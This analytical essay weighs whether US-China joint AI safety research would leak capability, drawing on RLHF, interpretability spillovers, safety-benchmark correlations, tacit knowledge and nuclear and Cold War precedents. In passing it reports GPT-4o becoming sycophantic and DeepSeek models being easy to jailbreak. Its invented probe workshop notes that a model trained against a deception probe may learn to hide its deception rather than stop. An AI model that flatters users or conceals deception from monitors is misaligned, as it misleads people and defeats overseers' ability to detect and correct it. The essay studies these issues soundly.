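Risk also depends on how people use a safer model. RAND warns that sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". When American officials decided not to give Pakistan devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, they similarly feared that better control would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness. If the rival puts a somewhat safer model in charge of something much more dangerous, total risk could rise even though the model was correctly measured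 as safer.

No one knows the percentages before doing the research, either. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds that a regulator who fixes the division of computing power before knowing how safety research will work loses little, unless safety work also advances capability. The model does not concern joint projects, but it suggests that this side effect is the part worth measuring early. Sheehan himself says someone should monitor the balance closely. If technical exchanges prove too risky, he would fall back on discussing broader approaches to testing.

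He also expects that future breakthroughs in testing and safety may come from China. Americans would then receive knowledge, and a Chinese official could make the same calculation about leakage to the United States.

### If AI speeds up AI research

People who think a lead of a few months matters a great deal usually expect AI to take over AI research. RAND says a lead of "even just months" could be an important advantage if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster.

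*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop that could cause one, in which AI systems do more of the research, the research produces better systems, and those do still more. But each advance tends to take more effort than the last. A number called r measures the balance between these two effects, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Central estimates from past data range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

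Other constraints might well get in the way. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on r as limited and the evidence on computing power as mixed, because experiments may need ever more of it. Training runs can take three months or more, and data may run short in fields where AI cannot quickly check its own answers. Several of the paper's authors work at American AI companies, and others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are university researchers.

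The expected loss from leakage rises sharply when one country's research speeds up and the other's doesn't, but not when both speed up equally. In the earlier example, the rival would find the technique in four months. If American research sped up tenfold while Chinese research did not, those four months would contain 40 months of progress at today's pace, and a 0.2 chance of losing them would be an expected loss of eight months of such progress. If both countries sped up tenfold, the rival would find the technique in about 12 days, and the expected loss would be 0.8 months of today's progress, as before. A 12-day lead is also useful only to someone who can act on it within 12 days.

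Anthropic expects this kind of imbalance. It argues that the American advantage in chips will compound, because more computing power allows more experiments and AI systems will increasingly run those experiments themselves. It puts the current American lead at several months or more and thinks tighter controls could extend it to 12–24 months, a lead it calls "enormously advantageous". Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that such controls would hold back, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It still supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts, which it thinks would go best while the United States is well ahead.

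A lead could also give a developer time to work on safety. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe, though he admitted that the plan might not work. On this view, leakage reduces safety as well as the leader's power, because it shortens the lead that a careful developer could use for safety work. This argument holds only if the leader does slow down. In Gan's model, a company that still has close rivals gains from going faster.

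*Mutually Assured Deregulation* questions whether such leads last. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion, yet the performance gap kept shrinking. If a lead will disappear within a year whatever anyone does, losing 0.8 months of it matters little. Anthropic would reply that the gap shrank because of smuggling and distillation, which policy could stop. The figures don't settle this because they measure how fast the gap shrank but not why, and they end before AI had taken over much of the research.

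Others doubt that the two countries are racing for the same thing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the free world's "very survival" will be at stake in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes him but denies that such a race is yet under way. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, agrees that China's best models trail by several months or more, but says Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and other sectors rather than to reach AGI. If the contest is over who uses AI most widely, getting a training technique four months early is probably worth little.

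Even a decisive lead might not make the leading country safer. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of such a lead could push a rival to act pre-emptively, and they list the spread of capabilities between countries as one thing that could help preserve checks on power.

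## Safety research that also makes models more capable

A joint project could leak capability even if the two teams discussed only safety, because some safety research also makes models more capable. Researchers call this side effect a capability externality. RAND describes three ways it can happen. A technique may improve both safety and capability. A developer may use a safety tool for another purpose. Or a discovery about how models work may later lead to a more efficient design.

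### Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of a technique that does both. Developers start with a model that has only learned to continue text. If someone asks it a question, it may well continue with more questions. They then take three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, if one answer scores d points more than another, the probability that people prefer it is 1/(1 + e^−d). A gap of one point means 73%, and a gap of two points means 88%.
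3. The original model answers many new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting point, because it might otherwise drift towards odd answers that score well without being any good.

These steps reward good behaviour and skill together. Suppose someone asks why a program keeps crashing. Raters will prefer a polite answer to a rude one and a correct answer to a wrong one. The reward model combines both preferences in a single score, so training pushes the original model towards answers that are both polite and correct. If someone asks for help with a poison, raters prefer a refusal, and the same procedure makes refusals more likely.

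How much capability the developer gains depends on what the raters judge. If every request were dangerous and raters rewarded only refusals, the model would learn to refuse and little else. In practice, developers want an assistant that people will pay for, so they also collect ratings on ordinary requests. The procedure also works for any set of values. RAND points out that raters could reward answers that reflect freedom and equality, or Chinese Communist Party ideology.

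Part of the gain probably comes from bringing out skills the model already had. The gain would still matter to someone worried about a rival, since a model that answers questions is far more useful than one that only continues the text. But developers in both countries have used the basic method for years, so explaining it to a Chinese partner would leak nothing. A project could still leak the ratings, the instructions to raters, or tricks for stopping a model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

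### A test that becomes a training target

RAND gives a test of whether a model can help conduct cyberattacks as an example of a tool that someone could repurpose. Such a test may consist of tasks, a simulated computer system in which the model can act, and a program that checks whether it succeeded, all of which reinforcement learning also needs.

Testers run the model on the tasks and record how often it succeeds. A developer could train the ability with the same tasks and scoring by running the model many times and, after each success, adjusting its parameters to make the successful steps more likely.

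A good test is not always good training material. If it has only a few dozen tasks, the model may memorise the solutions and fail at anything else. If the tasks are so hard that the model never succeeds, training has nothing to reinforce. The simulated system and the checking program are probably more useful to a rival than the tasks, because a developer who has them can write more tasks. A rival who had only the success rate would learn how capable a model is, but not how to improve one.

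### From induction heads to cheaper models

Interpretability research can affect capability less directly. RAND says that interpretability discoveries have inspired more efficient model designs in a few cases. The best known are H3 and Hyena. Such designs don't make models safer, but they make them easier to build for developers with fewer resources, such as Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips.

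Most large language models are transformers. Their central operation, attention, compares each token (a word or part of a word) with all earlier ones. If a text becomes eight times as long, attention takes 64 times as much computation. State space models instead keep a running summary of the text, so they need much less computation to process long texts. Until late 2022, however, they were clearly worse than transformers at language.

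Researchers at Anthropic studying the inner workings of transformers described components called induction heads. If a text has mentioned Kai-Fu Lee and later reaches the words "Kai-Fu", an induction head finds the earlier mention and copies "Lee". This helps with in-context learning, in which a model learns from its input without any change to its parameters. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) notes that studying in-context learning matters for safety because such learning makes it harder to anticipate how a model will behave after a long input.

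In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two toy tasks to find out what state space models lacked, and they connect these tasks to this work. In the induction task, a model has to recall the token that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". Attention solved both tasks, while the existing state space models did not.

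Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could not reliably recall a token that came after a particular event, or compare tokens from different parts of a text. They designed H3 to do both. It combines a short memory of the last few tokens, a long memory that can keep a token for the rest of the text, and two gates that work by multiplication. If "2" follows "a", the first gate lets "2" into the long memory. When "a" appears again, the second gate retrieves the "2".

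The results for language improved as well. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

| Design | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6. The toy tasks are an imperfect guide to language modeling, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both but predicted web text slightly better.

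*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3 and removed attention altogether. Poli and colleagues chose the design using a larger set of toy tasks, which they describe as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". At 355 million parameters, Hyena predicted text as well as a transformer while using roughly 20% less training computation, but a smaller version saved almost none. Hyena was also 100 times faster than highly optimised attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but had no speed advantage on short ones. Poli and colleagues tested only versions with fewer than a billion parameters, which are far smaller than frontier models.

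### How much credit interpretability deserves

Interpretability research influenced both designs, since both papers cite the work on induction heads as a basis for their tests. However, the designs might have appeared without it.

Before Anthropic's paper, researchers were already using recall tests to improve alternatives to attention that need less compute. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) tested whether models could retrieve the right value from a sequence of random pairs. The test exposed a memory limit in linear attention, one such alternative, and the paper proposed a new rule for updating the memory. Fu and colleagues took their associative recall test from an earlier source and say that linear attention loosely inspired H3. The interpretability work gave them a reason to think that recall mattered for language in general, which may have saved some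 time, but it did not give them the test or most of H3's components.

It is also uncertain how much the designs themselves mattered. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3 and Hyena, knew of no advance credited to interpretability that had lasted as models grew larger. Another commenter, in *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy*, doubted that interpretability had made any major contribution to capability that would not have happened anyway, and warned against judging a technique by the paper that introduces it. The warning is fair for H3 and Hyena because their inventors reported the results above.

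Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives the field more credit. He lists H3 among many cases in which interpretability led to better models, but he is an interpretability researcher answering sceptics, so he has a reason to be generous. He also counts informal studies of how networks behave as interpretability, which makes the field's influence look larger.

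Designers of more efficient models still rely on recall tests. *MDN* (2026) uses a version with many pairs and many queries, and calls it "highly predictive of language modeling performance". It compares its own design with Kimi Delta Attention, which it describes as optimised for associative recall and which comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) tests new designs on recall and on a long-range version of the induction task. So at least one Chinese developer has benefited from this line of research. But Moonshot's design builds on the memory rule from 2021, and all of this work was public, so the case is better evidence about open publication than about joint projects.

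Some people on the forum still think interpretability does more harm than good. One argues that any new understanding will mostly improve capability, because more people work on capability than on safety and capability is easier to improve. Another replies that this does not follow, because if there are already many ways to make models more capable, one more may add little, while a single workable approach to a hard safety problem could add a lot. The reply seems right in general, but less so for a developer short of chips, who may have few other ways to get the same performance.

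The safety benefits of interpretability are uncertain too. In 2025, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. Potts notes that people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its post-training and system prompt, without any publicly known help from interpretability. He is optimistic about the long run but says he cannot yet point to a safety success.

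### Measuring the overlap

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the main attempt to measure how far safety and capability overlap. The title means presenting capability gains as safety progress.

Ren and colleagues first gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. They used a standard statistical method to find the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They scored every safety test so that a higher result meant a safer model. For each safety test, they then calculated how closely the models' ranking on that test matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

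For comparison, two capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. These are some of their results:

| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
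| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. The table includes QuALITY, which researchers use to study scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Ren and colleagues complain that "scalable oversight" increasingly describes methods for improving mathematical performance. AI systems that automate safety research would probably also help capability research, because both involve designing experiments and writing code.

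The choice of measure can matter as much as the topic. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Suppose it rains on 70% of days. A forecaster who says 70% every day and one who says 100% or 0% and is always right are both perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, would be 0.21 for the first and 0 for the second, because it also measures how well they distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone.

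These figures are of limited use for judging joint research because they only show whether more capable models do better on a safety test. A government worried about leakage needs to know whether research that improves safety also improves capability. Someone might find a way to reduce a model's misconceptions without improving its other abilities, even though TruthfulQA scores track capability closely. A more direct experiment would apply a technique to one model and measure both safety and capability before and after.

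Even a test whose scores have a low or negative correlation with capability may be unsafe to share. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP a good safety test because a developer cannot improve the score just by building a more capable model. But the test counts wrong answers about weapons as successes. Anyone who counted right answers instead could use it to track progress towards a more dangerous model, which is the kind of reuse RAND describes.

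The study also leaves out interpretability, for which there were no well-established tests, so it doesn't cover H3 or Hyena. Its models date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change. One of their conclusions is probably less outdated than the correlations themselves. If a safety property improves whenever models become more capable, Chinese models will tend to acquire it without American help, so joint research on it would add less safety.

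### Whether safer systems invite bolder use

Safety research could also raise total risk without making a model more capable, if it leads people to take more risks with the model, as RAND's comparison with seatbelts and brakes suggests. RAND fears that more reliable AI would make China a stronger competitor, that the Chinese military might start a crisis by relying on systems that were only slightly safer, or that the effects of a catastrophic accident in China might spread beyond its borders.

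If a technique makes each use of a model 25% less likely to end in an accident, but people then use the model more than a third more often, the total number of accidents rises. If they also give it more dangerous work, a much smaller increase in use can cancel the benefit.

There is some reason to expect safety research to make models more capable as well. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers can use safety advances to make a system more suitable for deployment. Amodei has written that the opacity of AI models keeps them out of some uses, including decisions that the law requires someone to explain. Better interpretability would remove that obstacle.

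One reply is that developers deploy unsafe systems anyway. DeepSeek released models that were easy to jailbreak with standard methods, and American companies have kept building more capable agents after serious accidents. If poor safety isn't holding developers back, improving it cannot lead to much additional deployment.

This reply is convincing for chatbots and open-weight models, which companies release quickly to win users. It is weaker for weapons and critical infrastructure, where a failure could destroy the user's own equipment or kill its own people, so caution is more likely to be delaying adoption. Whether safety research speeds adoption in these areas depends on the research. A method that makes a model follow orders more reliably would encourage an army to use the model, while a test that exposes a fault might persuade the army to wait.

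In the early 1960s, American officials shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices meant to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but they later withheld such devices from Pakistan. They had less reason to fear that safer weapons would change Soviet behaviour, because the Soviet Union would presumably have kept its weapons ready with or without the devices.

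## Know-how and research directions passed on in conversation

A joint project can leak capability even if nobody hands over a file or reveals a secret. Researchers who work side by side pick up each other's skills. They can also often guess from ordinary technical conversation what the other side has been trying and how well it went.

### What a paper leaves out

Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, give the example of riding a bicycle. Most people can ride one, but few can explain how, and nobody teaches a child to ride from a long list of instructions. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes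 the pair's definition of explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and send without meeting.

In the early 1970s, another sociologist, Harry Collins, studied groups that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had developed. The design was in print, but Collins found no group that had built a working laser from written sources alone. The successful groups had all dealt with people who already had one, though some groups failed despite such contact. Even people with working lasers did not always know what made them work. For example, one wire had to be short, and a builder could make it short enough without knowing that its length mattered.

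MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that tacit knowledge is crucial even in nuclear weapons design, which relies on well-established physics and enormous computer programs. Their article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*, draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. One said the programs explained 95% of the physics at best, and sometimes only half. A new designer with a background in the right physics needed about five years to become useful. Another designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and could not do it. Much of the job was making mundane judgements. Factories sent the designers 150 to 200 reports a month on each weapon system about parts with nicks and scratches, and the designers decided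 which ones mattered.

The Soviet atomic bomb project also suggests that copying a weapon can take a lot of work even with a detailed design. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The leader of the Soviet project later said that his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

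Britain still needed five years to copy the atomic bomb, even though more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and wrote a manual from memory when they came home. None of them had made crucibles for molten plutonium, so none knew how to make one that wouldn't react with it. They had learned the skills of their own teams but much less about what other teams did. A visiting AI researcher would presumably also learn more about their own team's work than about other teams'.

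These delays make tacit knowledge look more important than it is. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, and the British project struggled to get skilled staff released from other government work. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists many other things a bomb programme needs, including money and institutions able to run a large construction project. Some of the American designers were also arguing against a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to stress how much their experience counted. And as far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every country that followed the United States succeeded with its first test, so although lack of contact slowed these countries down, it did not stop them.

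Software is easier to copy than a bomb, and when an AI paper is released with its code and model, a reader can often run the experiment and get nearly the same numbers. The paper may still leave out which settings are fragile, which promising results usually turn out to be errors, and what the researchers tried first. Someone who spent a month with the researchers would learn a good deal of that. The gap between what is published and what researchers know is probably largest for training a frontier model, since only a few people have done it and their companies publish little about how.

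### Learning what a rival is trying

Research directions leak when a rival learns which approaches are being tried, which work and which have failed. This takes much less contact than passing on tacit knowledge, and a single remark may be enough.

Even learning only that something is possible can help a rival. French officials and scientists in the early 1950s tended to think that only a superpower could build an atomic bomb. According to MacKenzie, Britain's successful test in 1952 undermined that belief, and the French government committed itself to a weapon two years later. The test gave France no design, but it made the project seem worth funding.

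Learning which approach worked helps a laboratory more than learning which ones failed. Suppose that exactly one of ten approaches to a problem works, that each takes a month to test, and that a laboratory tries them one at a time in random order. It will need 5.5 months on average to find the one that works. If a visitor reveals which one works, the laboratory needs one month, which is 4.5 months less. If she reveals only three that failed, it has seven left to try and needs four months on average, which is 1.5 months less.

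Fuchs's diagram, together with an official American history of the bomb project, gave Soviet scientists the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel, though they still had to do the experiments.

Scientists rarely publish failures, so conversation is one of the few ways to hear about them. One exception is DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The paper describes two approaches that DeepSeek tried without success, which were scoring each step of the model's reasoning and searching through many possible lines of reasoning. It adds that these failures do not prove that the approaches could never work. A rival that hears about a failure at a workshop has to make the same allowance, because the other team may have done the experiment badly, and repeating the experiment to make sure would take the work that the rival hoped to save.

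Questions also reveal information. If a visitor asks why a certain method becomes unstable in very large models, she has probably used it in one, and her laboratory has probably not solved the problem.

A refusal to answer can be just as informative. Suppose her hosts think there is a 30% chance that her company uses a particular method. She will decline to discuss it nine times out of ten if the company uses it, and one time in ten if it doesn't. When she declines, their estimate should rise to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. If she had a rule of never discussing any of the company's methods, the figure would stay at 30%. A friendly and reasonable person would naturally refuse only the sensitive questions, but that policy reveals the most.

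*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) discusses a related problem in unofficial talks between private US and Chinese experts. Participants may reveal how capable their country's AI is when their government would rather they didn't, which the paper calls "unintended capabilities disclosure". They may do this on purpose to build trust, or by accident, since it is hard to say what a company is investing in without indicating what it can already do.

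This kind of disclosure gives the rival no new ability by itself, so it becomes leakage only if the rival uses the information to choose better research. It can also do other damage, for example by showing the rival which weaknesses to attack. Its effect on racing is less clear. Guest and Williams cite two formal models of AI races. In the older model, more disclosure makes the race more dangerous, but in the newer one it does so only if a small lead greatly raises a competitor's chance of winning.

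### Two days at an invented workshop

Suppose that four Americans, most of them from one AI company, meet four Chinese researchers from a state-backed laboratory for two days to discuss probes. A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates something about the model, such as whether it is trying to deceive the person testing it. A model processes text in a series of layers, and a probe can read any of them. Both sides have agreed to discuss only published work and to run experiments only on an open-weight model that both already have, and everyone keeps to the agreement.

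| What happens | What the other side could infer | Why the inference could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the four Americans turn out to work on agents | The company worries about deception mainly in agents | They were the people who were free that week |
| Asked why her probe reads the middle layers, an American says the later ones never helped | The later layers are not worth trying, which her paper did not mention | It may be true only of her model |
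| A Chinese researcher asks whether probes stay reliable during tasks that last for hours | His laboratory runs agents on such tasks and has had trouble monitoring them | He read about the problem in an American paper |
| He says that he could repeat an experiment on a much larger model over a weekend | How much computing power his group can spare, at least roughly | He would have to borrow it |
| An American who has answered every other question won't say whether her company uses probes during training | It does, or it has tried to | Lawyers told her not to discuss training |
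| In the practical session, an American looks at one graph and throws out a promising result | Which graph to check first, and what a false result looks like | The check may not suit other models |
| A Chinese engineer makes the same experiment run in half the memory | How to save memory, and that his laboratory is often short of chips | The method is common, and the Americans had never needed it |

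Most of these inferences are weak, and some would be worthless to a developer. The remark about later layers might save the Chinese team two weeks of work on probes, but it would shorten the American lead in AI by much less, because probes are a small part of what either side does. The Americans also learn about as much from the conversation as the Chinese do. If the engineer's way of saving memory is new to the Americans, it is probably the most useful thing anyone there learns about building AI.

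The two exchanges that involve real skill, over the graph and the memory, happen in the practical session. A safety researcher who wants to use probes needs to know what a false result looks like, and may not learn it from a talk. Replacing the session with two days of talks would be easy, but it could lose the safety benefit along with most of the tacit knowledge, because the same demonstration supplies both.

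The refusal also has a drawback. Training a model to satisfy a probe might teach it to hide its deception rather than stop deceiving. If the American company has seen this happen, a warning could keep the Chinese laboratory from making the same mistake. If she keeps quiet, her hosts can still guess that the company has tried the method, but they won't learn from her that it is dangerous.

A laboratory would not learn much from one workshop, but if it sent people to ten and had them compare notes, it could check their inferences against each other and discard the wrong ones.

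### The locks that Washington shared and the ones it kept

Jeffrey Ding, the George Washington University scholar who favours keeping some test results private, studied an earlier version of this problem in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He asks when a country will help a rival keep its nuclear weapons safe and secure. An accidental or unauthorised explosion would hurt both countries, so both should want the rival to get this help, but the United States has sometimes given it and sometimes refused.

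His main example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union, its most dangerous enemy. The United States refused to provide such technology to China in the 1990s and to Pakistan in the early 2000s, although neither was as great a threat as the Soviet Union had been.

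Ding attributes this largely to the technology's complexity. If a safety device is simple, its owner can describe the general principle, and the rival's engineers can build their own version without any foreigner seeing their weapons. Bucknall and colleagues make the same point about the early locks, which American officials could explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Later locks were more sophisticated and more closely tied to the workings of the weapon. To help another country install something similar, American specialists would have had to work closely with its weapons designers, because much of the necessary knowledge was tacit. Each side would then have learned about the other's bombs. Such close contact also takes trust, which scientists in the two countries need years to build.

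If Ding is right, joint safety work exposes the most know-how when it is most needed. A rival can use a simple safety technology after reading a description of it, so joint work adds little, but a complex one may require joint work.

Complexity probably doesn't fully explain the refusals. The United States could have offered China or Pakistan the simple lock of the early 1960s, which it had already been willing to describe to the Soviet Union. By the time of the refusals, that lock may have been too easy to defeat, or so widely understood that nobody needed to be told about it. But the fear that Pakistan would keep better-controlled weapons at higher readiness applied to a simple lock as much as to a complex one.

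The United States and China also cooperated on some nuclear matters. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) describes work on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety that followed the political opening of the early 1970s. Around 2016 the two countries jointly opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Their rivalry has since ended official work on nuclear security, though experts from both sides met at the centre in July 2026. Much of this cooperation was technically demanding, so complexity alone did not rule it out, but it did not require anyone to open up a warhead.

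### Whether AI safety methods are simple or complex

Developers can pass on some AI safety measures in conversation. One developer can tell another that two people should have to approve any copying of a model's parameters, or that a person must confirm an agent's most dangerous actions. The listener can adopt either measure without showing anyone its systems.

Other methods are closer to the later locks. Elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test, depends on trial and error and on a feel for when the model could do better. Monitoring agents inside a company requires detailed knowledge of what those agents can access and which of their actions are normal. An outsider could not help much with monitoring without learning how the company works.

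Many methods have a simple part and a complex part. The three steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback can be explained on a page, but learning to keep a model from exploiting the reward model takes much longer. A government could let its researchers explain the steps but not the practical techniques that make them work, much as the United States described a lock for nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union and left it to build its own.

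How much people can learn from a description depends on their background. MacKenzie notes that people can fill the gaps in written instructions if they share the writers' technical culture or belong to a similar one. Chinese AI laboratories meet this condition, because they use much the same software and model designs as American ones and their staff read the same papers. A leading Chinese developer may therefore learn from a description what a less experienced partner could learn only through months of joint work. This makes close contact less necessary than it was for nuclear locks, but a careless description also reveals more.

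Unlike a nuclear laboratory, which could not demonstrate an advanced lock without a weapon to put it in, AI researchers can practise many safety methods on a model that is already public. They can therefore pass on skill without giving access to their own best systems, although the workshop shows that they would still reveal something about what they have been doing.

### How fast ideas spread anyway

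One could object that what researchers pass on in conversation matters little, because laboratories in both countries publish a great deal, researchers change employers, and Chinese developers are already close to the frontier.

DeepSeek's R1 shows how quickly an important idea can spread without a joint project. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that had learned to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning but gave few details. A little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model and published an account of its method. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had reproduced the effect in a small model playing a number game, using about $30 of computing.

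It isn't clear how much of DeepSeek's progress came from OpenAI. The release of o1 showed that the approach worked, which may have been the most useful hint. But DeepSeek had published R1's training algorithm seven months before o1 appeared, so it may already have been working toward the same approach. A secret revealed at a workshop in September 2024 would have saved DeepSeek four months at most. The Berkeley result suggests that once a company publishes both the method and the model, the idea reaches others in days. But that result was a small demonstration, and training a model as good as R1 took others much longer.

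Hiring transfers tacit knowledge more effectively than a workshop does. In 2025 ByteDance put Wu Yonghui, who had spent many years at Google, in charge of its basic AI research, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI. A new hire can apply what he knows every day and teach it to a whole team, so a Chinese company that has hired someone like this has less to gain from two days of talks with his former colleagues. But the knowledge goes to only one employer and gradually becomes out of date, so later conversations still have some value.

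Chinese developers are close to the frontier, so they have less left to learn but can make better use of a hint. Hecker recalls that when nuclear cooperation began, after the opening of the early 1970s, China was a latecomer and eager to learn, a description that does not fit DeepSeek.

 

The three objections are strongest for university research. If an American and a Chinese professor study probes together, most of what they learn will appear in a paper within months, and they may release the code too. Their conversations might save each side a few weeks of failed experiments.

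The objections are weaker for people who train frontier models. Their companies don't publish the most valuable details, and a rival can hire only a few of these people. R1 suggests that a capable competitor may need only months to match a single result, but it isn't much evidence of how long the competitor would take to acquire the unwritten skill behind a series of them. A safety researcher at such a company may have some of that skill without working on capability, because she shares an office and a computing cluster with the people who do.

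## Cold War scientific exchanges as channels for intelligence

From 1958 the United States exchanged scientists with the Soviet Union while Soviet intelligence ran a large programme to acquire Western technology. American officials later concluded that only a small share of the technology the Soviets acquired had left with visiting scientists, although they worried about long stays in American laboratories.

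### How the exchanges worked

In January 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on cultural, technical and educational exchanges, which let each side send a small number of students and researchers to the other's universities. The American and Soviet academies of sciences agreed on their own exchanges the following year. A science and technology agreement in May 1972 added joint projects in fields such as energy, water resources and chemical catalysis. The United States let it lapse in 1982, after the Polish government imposed martial law.

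Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982), in *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel*, report that several thousand Soviet citizens a year entered the United States under some kind of exchange. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) mentions only about 2,000 visitors a year from the whole Soviet bloc, not counting tourists, so the two reports probably counted different things. A 1982 CIA report, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), lists the fields that interested these visitors, including semiconductors, lasers, nuclear physics and, under computers, artificial intelligence.

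From the mid-1950s, an American interagency committee called COMEX advised on scientific exchange visits. If the American government was helping to pay for a visit, it saw the research plan before the visitor arrived and could refuse it or ask for changes. COMEX formally reviewed only about 7% of the programmes it screened. It found significant problems in about a third of those, or roughly 2% of all the programmes screened.

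The CIA was much more worried about one programme for graduate students and young faculty, run by the International Research and Exchanges Board (IREX). In each of the two years before the CIA's report, more than a third of the 50 proposals were completely unacceptable because they might have given away technology. Both sets of figures can be right if most exchange visitors came briefly or studied harmless subjects, while IREX placed researchers in university laboratories for months.

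One Soviet scientist got himself assigned to work on fuel-air explosives, which spread a cloud of fuel and then ignite it. The CIA thought he had almost certainly gone home to work on related weapons. He was probably Sergei Gubin, of a Moscow institute known for training military researchers. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says Gubin gained direct access to militarily important technology in 1977.

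### How Moscow decided what to collect

Soviet weapons design bureaus could request Western documents and equipment through an official system. The Military Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials VPK, reviewed each request. If it approved, it set aside money and assigned the request to one or more collecting agencies. In the late 1970s the VPK reserved about half a billion roubles a year for these purchases, or roughly $1.4 billion at 1980 purchasing power. Each ministry later assessed how much work the material had saved.

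In the mid-1970s, the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, received a request for technical documents on IBM's 370 computer, with IBM listed as the source. Soviet engineers used the 370 as the model for a computer of their own.

The Soviet State Committee for Science and Technology arranged scientific agreements with Western governments and also centrally processed the material that the VPK's collectors brought in. If the committee could not get a technology openly, it asked the intelligence services to obtain it secretly. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the report of a panel chaired by the physicist Dale Corson, advises assuming that almost every Soviet technical visitor had been briefed on what to look for. The quality of a visitor's report may also have affected his chances of travelling again. A visitor could therefore be a scientist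 with a real interest in his subject and still be collecting for the state.

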